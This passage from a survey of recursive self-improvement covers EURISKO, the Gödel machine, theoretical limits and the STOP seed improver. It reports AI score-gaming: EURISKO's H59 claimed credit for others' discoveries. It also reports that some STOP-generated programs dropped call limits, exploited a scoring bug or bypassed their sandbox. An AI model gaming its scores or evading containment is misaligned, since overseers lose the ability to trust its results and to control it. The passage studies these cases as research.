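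The new rule passed its preliminary test far more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, and the test ran no faster. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, another forbade generalising the preliminary test, and another forbade any change to the main connective in a slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how well they worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

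This is second-order improvement on a small scale, because the surviving rules affected how EURISKO made later rules. In another case, a rule that created new concepts operated on itself and produced a copy that ran only when there was plenty of computing time. The restriction made sense because the rule tended to use a lot of computing time. The copy's score rose, the original's fell, and EURISKO archived the original.

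### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came from *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to the fleet the game's designers had calculated to be the best possible.

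EURISKO altered the fleet and ran simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it listed the differences between winner and loser and turned them into candidate design rules, which it checked against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and ran more battles. The alterations were random at first, but the design rules increasingly restricted them. One of the more general rules was to go for a "nearly—but not quite—extreme solution".

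The final fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Most were slow, heavily armoured and carried many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. That idea came from a simulation in which the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat that enemy fire kept missing.

Nobody on Lenat's side had played the game before the tournament. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5 in the first exchange of fire, leaving 81 against 15. The next exchange left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1. Later opponents began to resign early. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that whenever Lenat was losing, he could leave only the unhittable ship in front, repair the rest, and effectively start again. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

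The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. The more general heuristics still applied, and EURISKO won again with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to LessWrong's wiki, the organisers threatened to cancel the contest if Lenat entered a third time. If so, they probably did it late, because Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 contest in a paper he revised three months after the second win.

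EURISKO had found mostly loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before. Lenat admitted that little of this would apply to a real navy, but that didn't matter for the tournament, because the simulator used to evaluate the designs followed the same rules.

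### Credit, pruning and bugs

Lenat ran the program overnight on one or more Xerox computers, for about 1,300 hours in total. Each morning he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his own favour, and said neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone. EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, but not, for instance, the power of fighters that could reach the battle without a carrier. Lenat also caught faulty design rules that EURISKO would have corrected only after wasting enormous amounts of computing time.

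EURISKO's own scoring had loopholes too. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a score of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it run and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found this kind of score-gaming hard to stop because the rules could also edit any safeguard he wrote. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't change it. The same kind of score-gaming has come back in modern coding agents.

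Another heuristic classified all machine-made heuristics as terrible and instructed EURISKO to delete them. It was machine-made itself, and was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

Lenat also wanted the program to improve its central control loop, the part that chose what to work on next. He stored the loop as records that EURISKO could edit, but reported that its changes "always resulted in bugs". Smaller edits to its own code sometimes worked. Lisp has two tests for equality, one thorough and the other faster but stricter, and EURISKO tried swapping one for the other throughout its code. Most swaps were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements.

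Even in productive subjects, EURISKO eventually ran short of new ideas. It had given the game Traveller its own list of tasks, but the list shrank as ideas became scarce, and days later the program merged it back into its general list for games. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and produced 1,000 candidate concepts, 200 of which were interesting. Of these, 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

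### How far the loop went

Unlike AM, EURISKO could change the rules it used to improve, and some of those changes helped, though how much is harder to say. The clearest comparison comes from a simulation of biological evolution, in which animals competed and the fittest reproduced with mutations. There was almost no progress when the mutations were random, but progress was rapid when they were guided by heuristics that EURISKO had worked out. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, all of which helped it survive the cold.

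That comparison is good evidence that the new rules made EURISKO better at designing animals, but it doesn't show that EURISKO became better at finding rules. Neither of Lenat's 1983 papers compares the heuristics that early and late versions of the program found in the same new subject. H12 and the rule that replaced itself are individual cases, and Lenat described his examples as anecdotal.

EURISKO's self-improvement also wasn't fully automatic. The program could propose, test and install a rule overnight, but a person checked its decisions every morning. Nobody knows how long it would have kept producing good rules without those checks, or whether rules like H59 would have come to dominate.

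### Why it stalled

Lenat's explanation in 1983 was mostly that a program needs a representation in which small edits tend to make sense. Four years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a paper he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, he said he had expected computing time to be the limit and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations. He now thought instead that AM and EURISKO had known too little to begin with. He compared them to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees.

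In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) estimated that EURISKO had about ten thousand pieces of knowledge and a six-year-old about a billion. People learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program with very little knowledge has little to build on. His solution was Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system could learn mostly on its own. He expected it to reach that point around the end of 1994, but it never did, and the project went on adding knowledge for decades.

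In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson took Lenat's side. He argued that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that people overrate clever architecture. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had lacked insight, meaning knowledge abstract enough to shorten a search. He argued that without such insight, EURISKO gained little from access to its own heuristics.

H12 supports Yudkowsky's view. A programmer who understood the purpose of a preliminary test would see that loosening it only lets through more cases for the next test to reject. EURISKO had to make the change and run it to find this out, and then it wrote several bans without knowing which was right. More everyday facts, such as that water flows downhill, wouldn't have helped. Lenat could fairly reply that understanding a preliminary test is also knowledge, and in 1983 he attributed the bugs in the control loop partly to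 an "inadequate mastery of programming". So they disagree mainly about what knowledge EURISKO lacked. Lenat expected broad everyday knowledge to speed up learning, while on Yudkowsky's account the program would also have to understand why its own methods work.

The Traveller results complicate Lenat's later view. In 1983 he had suggested that a lack of common sense *helped* EURISKO, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. The two views are compatible, since ignorance may help a program find odd designs in a game few people have explored and still leave it unable to tell which new ideas are worth pursuing. But his 1983 suggestion implies that more knowledge wouldn't have helped in every domain.

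Researchers could have tested part of Lenat's explanation at the time, for example by doubling what EURISKO knew at the start and measuring how much longer it kept going. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done such follow-up work even on AM, and for that reason called AM a "methodological failure". Cyc wasn't much of a test, because it never reached the stage where Lenat expected learning to take off. Language models now hold far more general knowledge than Cyc ever did, so agents that use them to rewrite their own code are a better test of Lenat's explanation than any he could run himself.

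## The Gödel machine, a self-rewriter that must prove each change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite was worth making. EURISKO, by contrast, could evaluate a new rule only by running it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The Gödel machine is probably the most rigorous design proposed for a self-improving system, but it has stayed almost entirely theoretical.

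### How a rewrite happens

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning program, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the software by pairing each candidate rewrite, a program that Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, with an attempted proof that running it would be beneficial.

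The proofs start from axioms, which the machine accepts without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the environment, perhaps only as a set of possible ways the world might respond
- the rewards and costs, and the utility function that the machine should maximise
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability

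A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code.

A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*].

Here *s* is everything in the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r* is the reward at each time step, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and E means the expected value. The calculation includes time, so an hour of proof search lowers the expected reward if the machine could have spent that hour earning rewards.

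The searcher must build proofs from six instructions, none of which can add an invalid step. One copies an axiom into the proof, and another applies a rule of logic to earlier lines. A third turns something the machine has observed in its own memory, such as an input from outside, into a theorem. Proofs can therefore draw on the machine's experience as well as its initial axioms.

The search ends when it proves a "target theorem" of this form:

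*u*(*s* with switchbit = 1, *Env*) > *u*(*s* with switchbit = 0, *Env*).

The switchbit is a bit of memory. Setting it to 1 hands control to *switchprog*, while leaving it at 0 lets the old software keep running and searching. The theorem refers to a specific moment slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. A short routine confirms that this moment hasn't passed, sets the bit, waits, and runs *switchprog*.

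The machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the agent has no food, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying at home, so it rewrites that small part of its plan and leaves the rest for later.

### Why it doesn't settle for the first improvement

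Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses the concern that a program that accepts any provable improvement could take a small gain and miss a larger one. According to the theorem, whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof takes only a few lines, because the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes whatever the old software would do later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 with its present software and 110 with a rewrite it has just found. If further searching would lead to a total of 150, even after the delay, then the utility of not switching is 150, and the machine can't prove that switching is better, so it keeps searching.

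A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would otherwise have found, given its axioms and utility function. If the searcher is so poor that it would never find anything else, a tiny improvement counts as optimal. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but strictly they must be true as well, because consistent axioms can still lead to false conclusions about the machine or its surroundings.

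Most learning systems have a fixed part that does the improving. A designer could add a second program to improve that part, and a third to improve the second, but the top level would always be fixed. In the Gödel machine, the proof searcher is stored in the same memory as everything else and is also described by the axioms, so a rewrite can change or replace it. A proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must also cover every later rewrite that it affects. Schmidhuber describes all the possible meta-levels as "collapsed into one". The machine can therefore improve how it improves itself, which is second-order improvement, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

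The machine could change its hardware as well as its software. If it would run for 100 years, it might prove that spending ten of them building faster hardware would increase its total reward. It could also make itself less intelligent. If pressing the same lever forever brought the most reward, the best rewrite might delete the proof searcher and make the machine press the lever faster.

Lenat eventually had to stop EURISKO's rules from modifying part of the program, because rules like H59 kept raising their own scores. Schmidhuber's design protects almost nothing except some parts of the hardware, such as the clock. A rewrite that replaced the utility function with one that gave enormous rewards would first have to be better according to the present function. This prevents the kind of score inflation seen with H59, provided the present function measures what the designers want.

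### When no proof turns up

The initial searcher tries small programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If a quick proof-generating program exists, the search takes at most a constant multiple of that program's running time, but the constant can be enormous. In a language with ten instructions, a 20-instruction program might get one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If it needs a thousand steps to produce its proof, the search could take around 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second.

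Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its searcher and so reduce the constant, which earlier designs with fixed searchers couldn't do. But it has to find the first useful proof with its original searcher. He suggested supplying some useful theorems at the start, but left open which ones. Automated provers have become far stronger since he wrote, so the computation needed for search is a weaker objection than it used to be.

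Some good rewrites may have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide nontrivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the machine will ignore improvements it can't prove, and that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He adds that a real machine faces only a limited number of events in its lifetime, so theorems about infinitely many cases often won't matter.

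The comparison with humans is unconvincing, because engineers often adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove are improvements. A defender of the design could reply that the machine can also use tests, by treating the results as theorems and proving that, given those results, a change raises *expected* utility. But the proof then needs axioms about how well the results will carry over to the rest of the machine's lifetime, and somebody has to write them. That may be manageable for a program that sorts lists, but nobody knows how to do it for one that works with people, including I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine. If the axioms are wrong, the machine can make a harmful rewrite even though its proof is valid.

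The utility function creates a similar difficulty. If its designers leave out something they care about, the machine won't account for it when optimising, and won't add it later unless doing so increases utility as measured by the old function.

Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying programs relied on measurement. Their "success-story algorithm" periodically undid any changes that hadn't led to faster reward. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that recent systems have also replaced proofs with statistical tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but evaluates its changes by benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement. A prover or a good test could still settle many individual cases.

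### Trusting a successor

Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is one that justifies a rewrite doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. This proof may be harder than he suggests, because a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it triggers are good. To prove that they are, the machine seems to need a general guarantee that whatever its axioms prove is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. According to the theorem, a system that can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" can also prove P. If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove this statement for P as 0 = 1, and could therefore prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* lists this among the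 obstacles to RSI, because a system would need such a guarantee to check that modified versions of itself still pursued its original goal.

The Gödel machine can still run. Its checking routine acts on a target theorem without testing whether the axioms are trustworthy, because the designers have already decided to trust them. The difficulty comes when the machine has to justify a successor that will act on its own proofs in the same way. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, which a stronger system can sometimes prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. It could also limit itself to changes whose value doesn't depend on later proofs, such as a faster solver. Löb's theorem therefore causes problems for the rewrites that matter most to recursion, but it doesn't block every rewrite. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*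 (Wang, 2018) still described how a program should reason about its own future behaviour and rewrites as an open problem.

Too much self-trust would cause a different problem. If a machine concludes that it will make a useful change later, and that waiting does no harm, it has no reason to make the change now. The same reasoning applies tomorrow, so it may never make the change. Yampolskiy includes this "procrastination paradox" in his list. It should rarely affect a machine that maximises total reward, because an improvement adds no reward until the machine installs it. Schmidhuber also gives a version of the target theorem with ≥ instead of >, which lets the machine make a change after proving that the change does no harm.

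### How much information rewriting adds

Other researchers have looked for limits that would apply even if a system could evaluate its changes perfectly. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a model of agents that improve themselves without outside selection or advice. Three months later he announced his own model and a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial".

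In Mahoney's model, as Yampolskiy summarises it, a goal is a function that scores a program's output. A program has that goal if its score never falls as it runs and always eventually rises again. A recursively self-improving program outputs another program that does better at the same goal, which outputs a better one still, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th program, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

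The reason is that you can reproduce the millionth program from just the first one and the number of times to run the process. That number takes about 20 bits to write down, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits of information. A billion add about 30. In the same email discussion, Peter de Blanc had given the example of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the original, so some descendants must be more complex, even though only the model number has changed.

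Algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of improvement, so Yampolskiy goes too far in concluding that self-rewriting could add very little knowledge in practice. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that the fastest way to increase a living thing's complexity would be to make millions of random changes to it. A LessWrong discussion, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, adds that a program can model the world better without being more complex. Complexity also doesn't measure running time. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible game, though it would take far too long to run in practice. A program could therefore improve from beginner to near-perfect play while adding almost no information in Mahoney's sense.

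Mahoney's limit also applies only to a closed system without random choices. A system that runs experiments isn't closed, because each result gives it new information. A language model that trains only on its own output is closer to his case.

Yampolskiy argues more generally that a program that can't solve a problem can't rewrite itself into one that can, because the rewriting would count as part of solving it. This argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve eventually", but people interested in self-improvement mostly want to know whether a system could solve a problem soon.

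### A fast loop with an expensive judge

Wang's model is more encouraging. It has a finite set of programs, each of which writes other programs with fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program and switches to the newly written one if that has a better score. A program's score is the expected number of steps to reach one target program, so it measures how good the program is at leading to better ones. Wang works through a case with four programs, here called A to D, where A is the target.

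| Program | What it writes | Expected steps to reach A |
|---|---|---|
| A | (the target) | 0 |
| B | A 75% of the time, C 25% | 1.33 |
| C | Each of the four equally often | 2.67 |
| D | B 58% of the time, itself 42% | 3.06 |

If C had to find A alone, it would need four steps on average. Letting B take over whenever C happens to write B cuts the average to 2.67, entirely because B is a better improver.

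Wang then simulated sets of up to about a million programs, starting from a program that wrote others at random. Each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of steps to reach the target, so the time needed grew with the logarithm of the number of programs. In the largest set, guessing at random would have taken about a million attempts on average.

The loop is fast because Wang calculated beforehand how far every program is from the target. Calculating these scores took longer than checking every program to find it. Wang suggests judging programs by their performance on test design tasks instead, but leaves open what happens when the scores are noisy or biased.

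The logarithmic result also comes from simulations, with no proof that it holds generally. Wang let nearly every program write between 10 and 100 others chosen at random, and in a random network like that, a short route usually leads from any program to any other. Real programs may not have such short routes between them. EURISKO's early rules mostly produced broken variants of themselves, and a search can't get far if almost every new program is broken.

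### What no amount of rewriting can compute

Chen and colleagues cite a result by Chien-Ping Lu that sounds more damaging. They say it shows that repeated internal revision can't produce "the qualitative capability jump that RSI narratives casually assume". Lu has since revised and retitled the paper, and the new version makes it clearer that the result rules out little.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, uses A to mean all the sources of answers that a system can consult. The system's "layer" contains every yes-or-no task that some program with access to A could decide, given unlimited time and memory. Lu proves that a system can't leave its layer by rewriting itself, even if it replaces its evaluator and its improver. The proof assumes that a program with access to A could carry out each step of the rewriting. A single program with that access could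 then simulate the system's whole history, so it could decide anything the final version could.

Training doesn't get around this limit either, because a finished set of weights is a finite string that a programmer could copy into a program. New sources of information can extend what the system can decide, but only if they supply answers it couldn't have computed from A. In particular, a self-rewriting system can never solve its own version of the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

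This is a real limit, but even with no outside help, the layer contains every task that any ordinary computer could complete. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would be in the same layer as a Gödel machine. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside it, since designing better machines doesn't require solving the halting problem. Lu agrees that the theorem sets no ceiling on practical improvement. One of the paper's examples is a system that keeps storing answers and so responds quickly to more and more questions. Chen and colleagues also accept that none of the known limits caps what bounded self-improvement could achieve with people directing it.

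Lu tested self-revision on a small scale, with programs that learned a rule by asking a teacher questions. When the typical inputs changed, a program that revised its own list of questions could determine about 50% of answers with certainty, averaged over the course of its questioning, compared with 9% for a program with a fixed list. But a standard method that always picked the most useful next question did slightly better, at 53%, with far less computation.

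The paper also bears on the choice between proofs and tests. Suppose a learner knows that a number satisfies a rule when an odd number of certain binary digits are 1, but knows only that those digits are among the last three. It asks whether 3, 5 and 6 satisfy the rule, and the answers are no, yes and yes. These answers fit both "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" and "the third digit from the end is 1", which give different answers for 1. If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, it could have worked out the right answer for every number.

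The learner can choose a sufficient set of questions here because it knows exactly which rules are possible. Lu proves that no general procedure can find such a set from the code of arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. An agent that accepts changes to its own code when they pass a test suite usually has no guarantee that the tests are sufficient, so a change that passes may still fail on an untested input.

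## The Self-Taught Optimizer and the seed improver

A seed improver is a starting program that improves other programs and is then given its own code to improve. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one around GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 rewrote the program over several rounds, and the new versions were usually better at improving other code. GPT-4 itself never changed, so the researchers said their system was "not full recursive self-improvement".

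### How the seed improver works

The seed improver that Zelikman and colleagues wrote is a Python function of about twenty lines. It takes a solution to some task (a piece of code), a utility function that scores solutions, and access to a language model. It prompts the model with the solution and the utility function's source code, and asks it to think of a "novel and non-trivial" improvement and then write it. It requests several answers at once, scores them all with the utility function, and returns the best.

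In symbols, an improver *I* takes a utility function *u*, a solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new solution:

*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*).

Nothing in the function refers to a particular task, so *s* can be any program, including the improver. The only extra requirement is a way of scoring improvers. STOP uses the meta-utility, which is an improver's average result over a set of tasks *D*:

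*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)).

The sum runs over every task in *D*, each with its own utility function and starting solution, and |*D*| is the number of tasks. Each new improver is then the previous one applied to itself, with meta-utility as the goal:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

The seed is *I*₀, and the researchers choose the number of rounds beforehand. In Gong and colleagues' notation, the harness and the updater that changes it are the same piece of code.

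### One round with made-up scores

Suppose *D* contains three tasks. The seed receives its own code and prompts GPT-4 for three new versions. To score a version, the system runs it on each task. During each run, the version makes its own calls to GPT-4 and returns an improved solution.

| Improver | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Meta-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
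| A: keeps the three best solutions and extends each | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B: changes random characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C: asks for bolder rewrites | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The seed returns A, which has the highest average, although C did better on the first task. In the next round, A receives its own code. Suppose its new candidates score 0.66, 0.64 and 0.51. The seed's final step compares new candidates only with one another, not with the program they would replace. If A has kept that step, it returns the candidate with 0.66, even though that candidate scores lower than A.

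Each round takes many model calls, because scoring an improver means running it on every task. In the main experiment, each round of a run took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

### Stronger and weaker models

For that experiment, Zelikman and colleagues chose a problem called learning parity with noise. Each input is a string of ten bits, and its label depends, as in Lu's example, on whether an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. A program receives 100 labelled strings, some with wrong labels, and has to predict the correct labels of 20 new ones. Guessing gets about 50% right. The problem is hard but quick to score, and its solutions are less widely available online than those of better-known problems.

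With GPT-4, the seed's solutions averaged 61%. On instances that the loop hadn't used, the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. Individual runs sometimes got worse, partly because an improver that is better at the task isn't necessarily better at rewriting itself.

GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, started higher, at 65%. GPT-4 had tried more ambitious solutions that often ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. But GPT-3.5 was much worse at improving the improver. Only 3 of its 25 runs gained at least 3%, and its average performance fell. Performance also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, but more gradually, because many of its edits were harmless changes, such as edits to documentation.

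Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as replacing text in random lines, did little harm to short programs but often broke longer ones. If each line has a 2% chance of damage, a 10-line solution stays intact about 82% of the time, but a 60-line improver only about 30%. In other runs, most of the proposed improvers were so harmful that an improver that returned its input unchanged could be selected as the best, and progress stopped.

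STOP tested models from 2023. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six frontier models each improved their own harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with no other model involved. All six scores rose by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, although two started above 83%. Far more models can now do what only GPT-4 managed in STOP, at least on tasks with a clear score.

### The strategies GPT-4 wrote

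GPT-4 most often turned the seed into a beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions and extends each one. Other versions improved a program one function at a time. Some used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution so that the search doesn't get stuck, but does so less often as the search continues. Others chose what to try next from options with uncertain payoffs, and gave some attempts to options they had rarely tried.

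This version of GPT-4 was trained on data up to 2021, before researchers published most such methods for language models. Some of the beam searches resemble Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that explores several lines of reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues are cautious about how much to credit GPT-4, since the underlying search methods are decades old. Its contribution was to apply them to language model requests without being told to use any of them.

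It also wrote many genetic algorithms. Most were useless because they changed random characters or joined halves of two programs at arbitrary points, which nearly always breaks code, just as EURISKO's early edits broke long rules. A few instead used the language model to change and combine programs, which is far more likely to produce code that runs.

The improvements tended to get smaller over time. Later rounds mostly refined an existing idea, for instance by storing scores to avoid calculating them twice. There were exceptions, such as a ten-round run in which the seventh improvement introduced alternating between exploring new solutions and refining good ones. Lenat had blamed EURISKO's slowdown on a lack of knowledge, but GPT-4 had vastly more knowledge than EURISKO and its ideas still became less novel. This counts against his explanation, but only weakly, because the runs were short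 and the tasks narrow.

Some programs GPT-4 wrote also got around the rules. The researchers put the limits on model calls in the seed's prompt. Later versions dropped these limits as a simplification, and the loop selected programs that ignored them because those programs scored higher. Another program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape and received an accuracy of over 1,000%. For example, comparing a column of 20 predictions with a row of 20 answers gives 400 comparisons. If half match by chance, dividing those 200 matches by 20 gives 1,000%.

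In a separate test, the researchers requested 10,000 improvements to a seed that ran code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. About 0.42% of GPT-4's versions contained code that would bypass the sandbox, compared with 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A warning not to change the sandbox setting made no significant difference. GPT-4's comments typically gave efficiency as the reason for the bypass.

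### Five tasks the improver hadn't seen

The researchers then took an improver from the fourth round of the parity experiment and used it unchanged on five other tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT: satisfying many logical conditions at once | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
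| Maxcut: splitting a network to cut the most links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five. This is close to the test for second-order improvement, but the two versions didn't have quite the same resources. The seed's code requests one batch of candidates, while the improved version's code requests three, with different settings for how varied the answers should be. Making more attempts usually improves the best answer, even if the method is no better.

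On 3-SAT, extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. If one batch averages 21.2%, the best of three independent batches can average at most 1 − (1 − 0.212)³, or about 51%, but the improved improver reached 75.1%. For the other four tasks, the same calculation doesn't rule out that extra attempts account for the whole gain. The parity experiment had a fairer baseline, a simple program that spent its entire budget on repeated improvement. It scored 64.2%, about three points above the seed, without any self-improvement.

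The tasks also matter because *D* contained only five copies of one parity task. The paper includes a guarantee that an improver's average on *n* random tasks will be close to its true average, but the margin of error is

ε = √[(*l* ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ))/*n*],

where *l* is the maximum length of the program, |Σ| the number of possible characters, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. For programs of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 460,000 tasks. The evidence that STOP's improver generalises therefore comes almost entirely from the table.

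Extra attempts were a serious problem for later work too. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without access to the tests, three models averaged 68.2% with their original harness and 67.4% after revising it. When the models made five separate attempts and picked the one they judged best, they averaged 72.3%. Access to the tests widened the gap, with separate attempts averaging 82.0% and a revised harness 69.7%.

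This comparison omits one advantage of a revised harness, which is that people can reuse it on new tasks without repeating the search. But Wang and colleagues found that the gains carried over poorly to tasks not used in the search. Harness revision did better in long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games, it beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80%.

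Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated such gains by source in *Harness-Delta Attribution*. In 21 cases where revising a harness significantly raised scores, an average of 54% of the gain came from exploiting quirks of the benchmark and 14% from extra computation. At most, the remaining third or so would carry over to other tasks. This share varied a lot, and was larger on real software problems than on a mathematics test where the revised harnesses had learned which answer choice was usually correct.

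### Improving tasks and improving improvers

STOP's meta-utility scores an improver by how well it improves ordinary solutions. The researchers assumed that an improver good at this would probably also be good at improving itself. The assumption is plausible, since both jobs involve editing code to raise a score, but GPT-3.5's random replacements show how it can fail.

The paper's appendix describes a score that measures how well an improver improves both task solutions and itself. With probability λ, the system tests the improver on a task. Otherwise, the improver rewrites itself, and the new version faces the same random choice. At λ = ¼, the system applies an improver four times on average, including the final application to a task. An improver's score therefore also depends on how good its successors are. The researchers didn't use this score in their experiments because it takes more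 computation.

*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect. Its system starts each task with the same harness and revises it. The system also keeps a library of lessons about which revisions worked, which guides later revisions. Libraries built with more exploration led to better revisions on later tasks, even when the system did no extra testing on those tasks. A library built on one set of professional tasks also helped on another. This is second-order improvement with a frozen model, although the library is the only part of the revision procedure that changes.

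The most direct test is to have an improved agent do the improving. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried this with a later self-editing agent, but with three runs for each agent, they couldn't tell whether it improved agents any better than a human-built agent did.

### What a seed needs, and who supplied it

A seed improver can't start from nothing. In STOP, people supplied almost everything it needed.

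| Requirement | In STOP | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to write code | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| A way to run code | Python, with time limits | The researchers |
| A starting goal | The meta-utility, and a prompt to raise it | The researchers |
| A loop | A fixed number of rounds | The researchers |
| Tests against regression | Scores for new candidates, but no comparison with the current version | The researchers, in part |

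The seed improver does not compare new solutions with the original. This is a weakness, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a bad change can lead to further deterioration. GPT-4 added the comparison in at least one case. The improver from the ten-round run puts the original on its list of the best solutions so far, and replaces it only with a solution that scores higher.

The goal also depends on the seed. If the seed's last step returned the lowest-scoring candidate instead of the highest, the same loop would select for worse programs, at least until one of them happened to reverse that step.

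Within a run, no one reviewed new improvers before they took over, so the loop was closed. But the improvers were not allowed to change the meta-utility, which makes STOP bounded self-refinement by the standard of Chen and colleagues.

A seed improver is also much smaller than Yudkowsky's seed AI, which was supposed to understand itself. It is a program with one job and no understanding. Any understanding the system has is in GPT-4, which could read the improver's code and identify useful changes, such as keeping several candidates, but couldn't inspect or edit its own weights. Yudkowsky had expected general intelligence to take most of the effort. In STOP, OpenAI had already done that work at great expense by training GPT-4, and about twenty lines of Python were enough to start the loop.

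### What a frozen model limits

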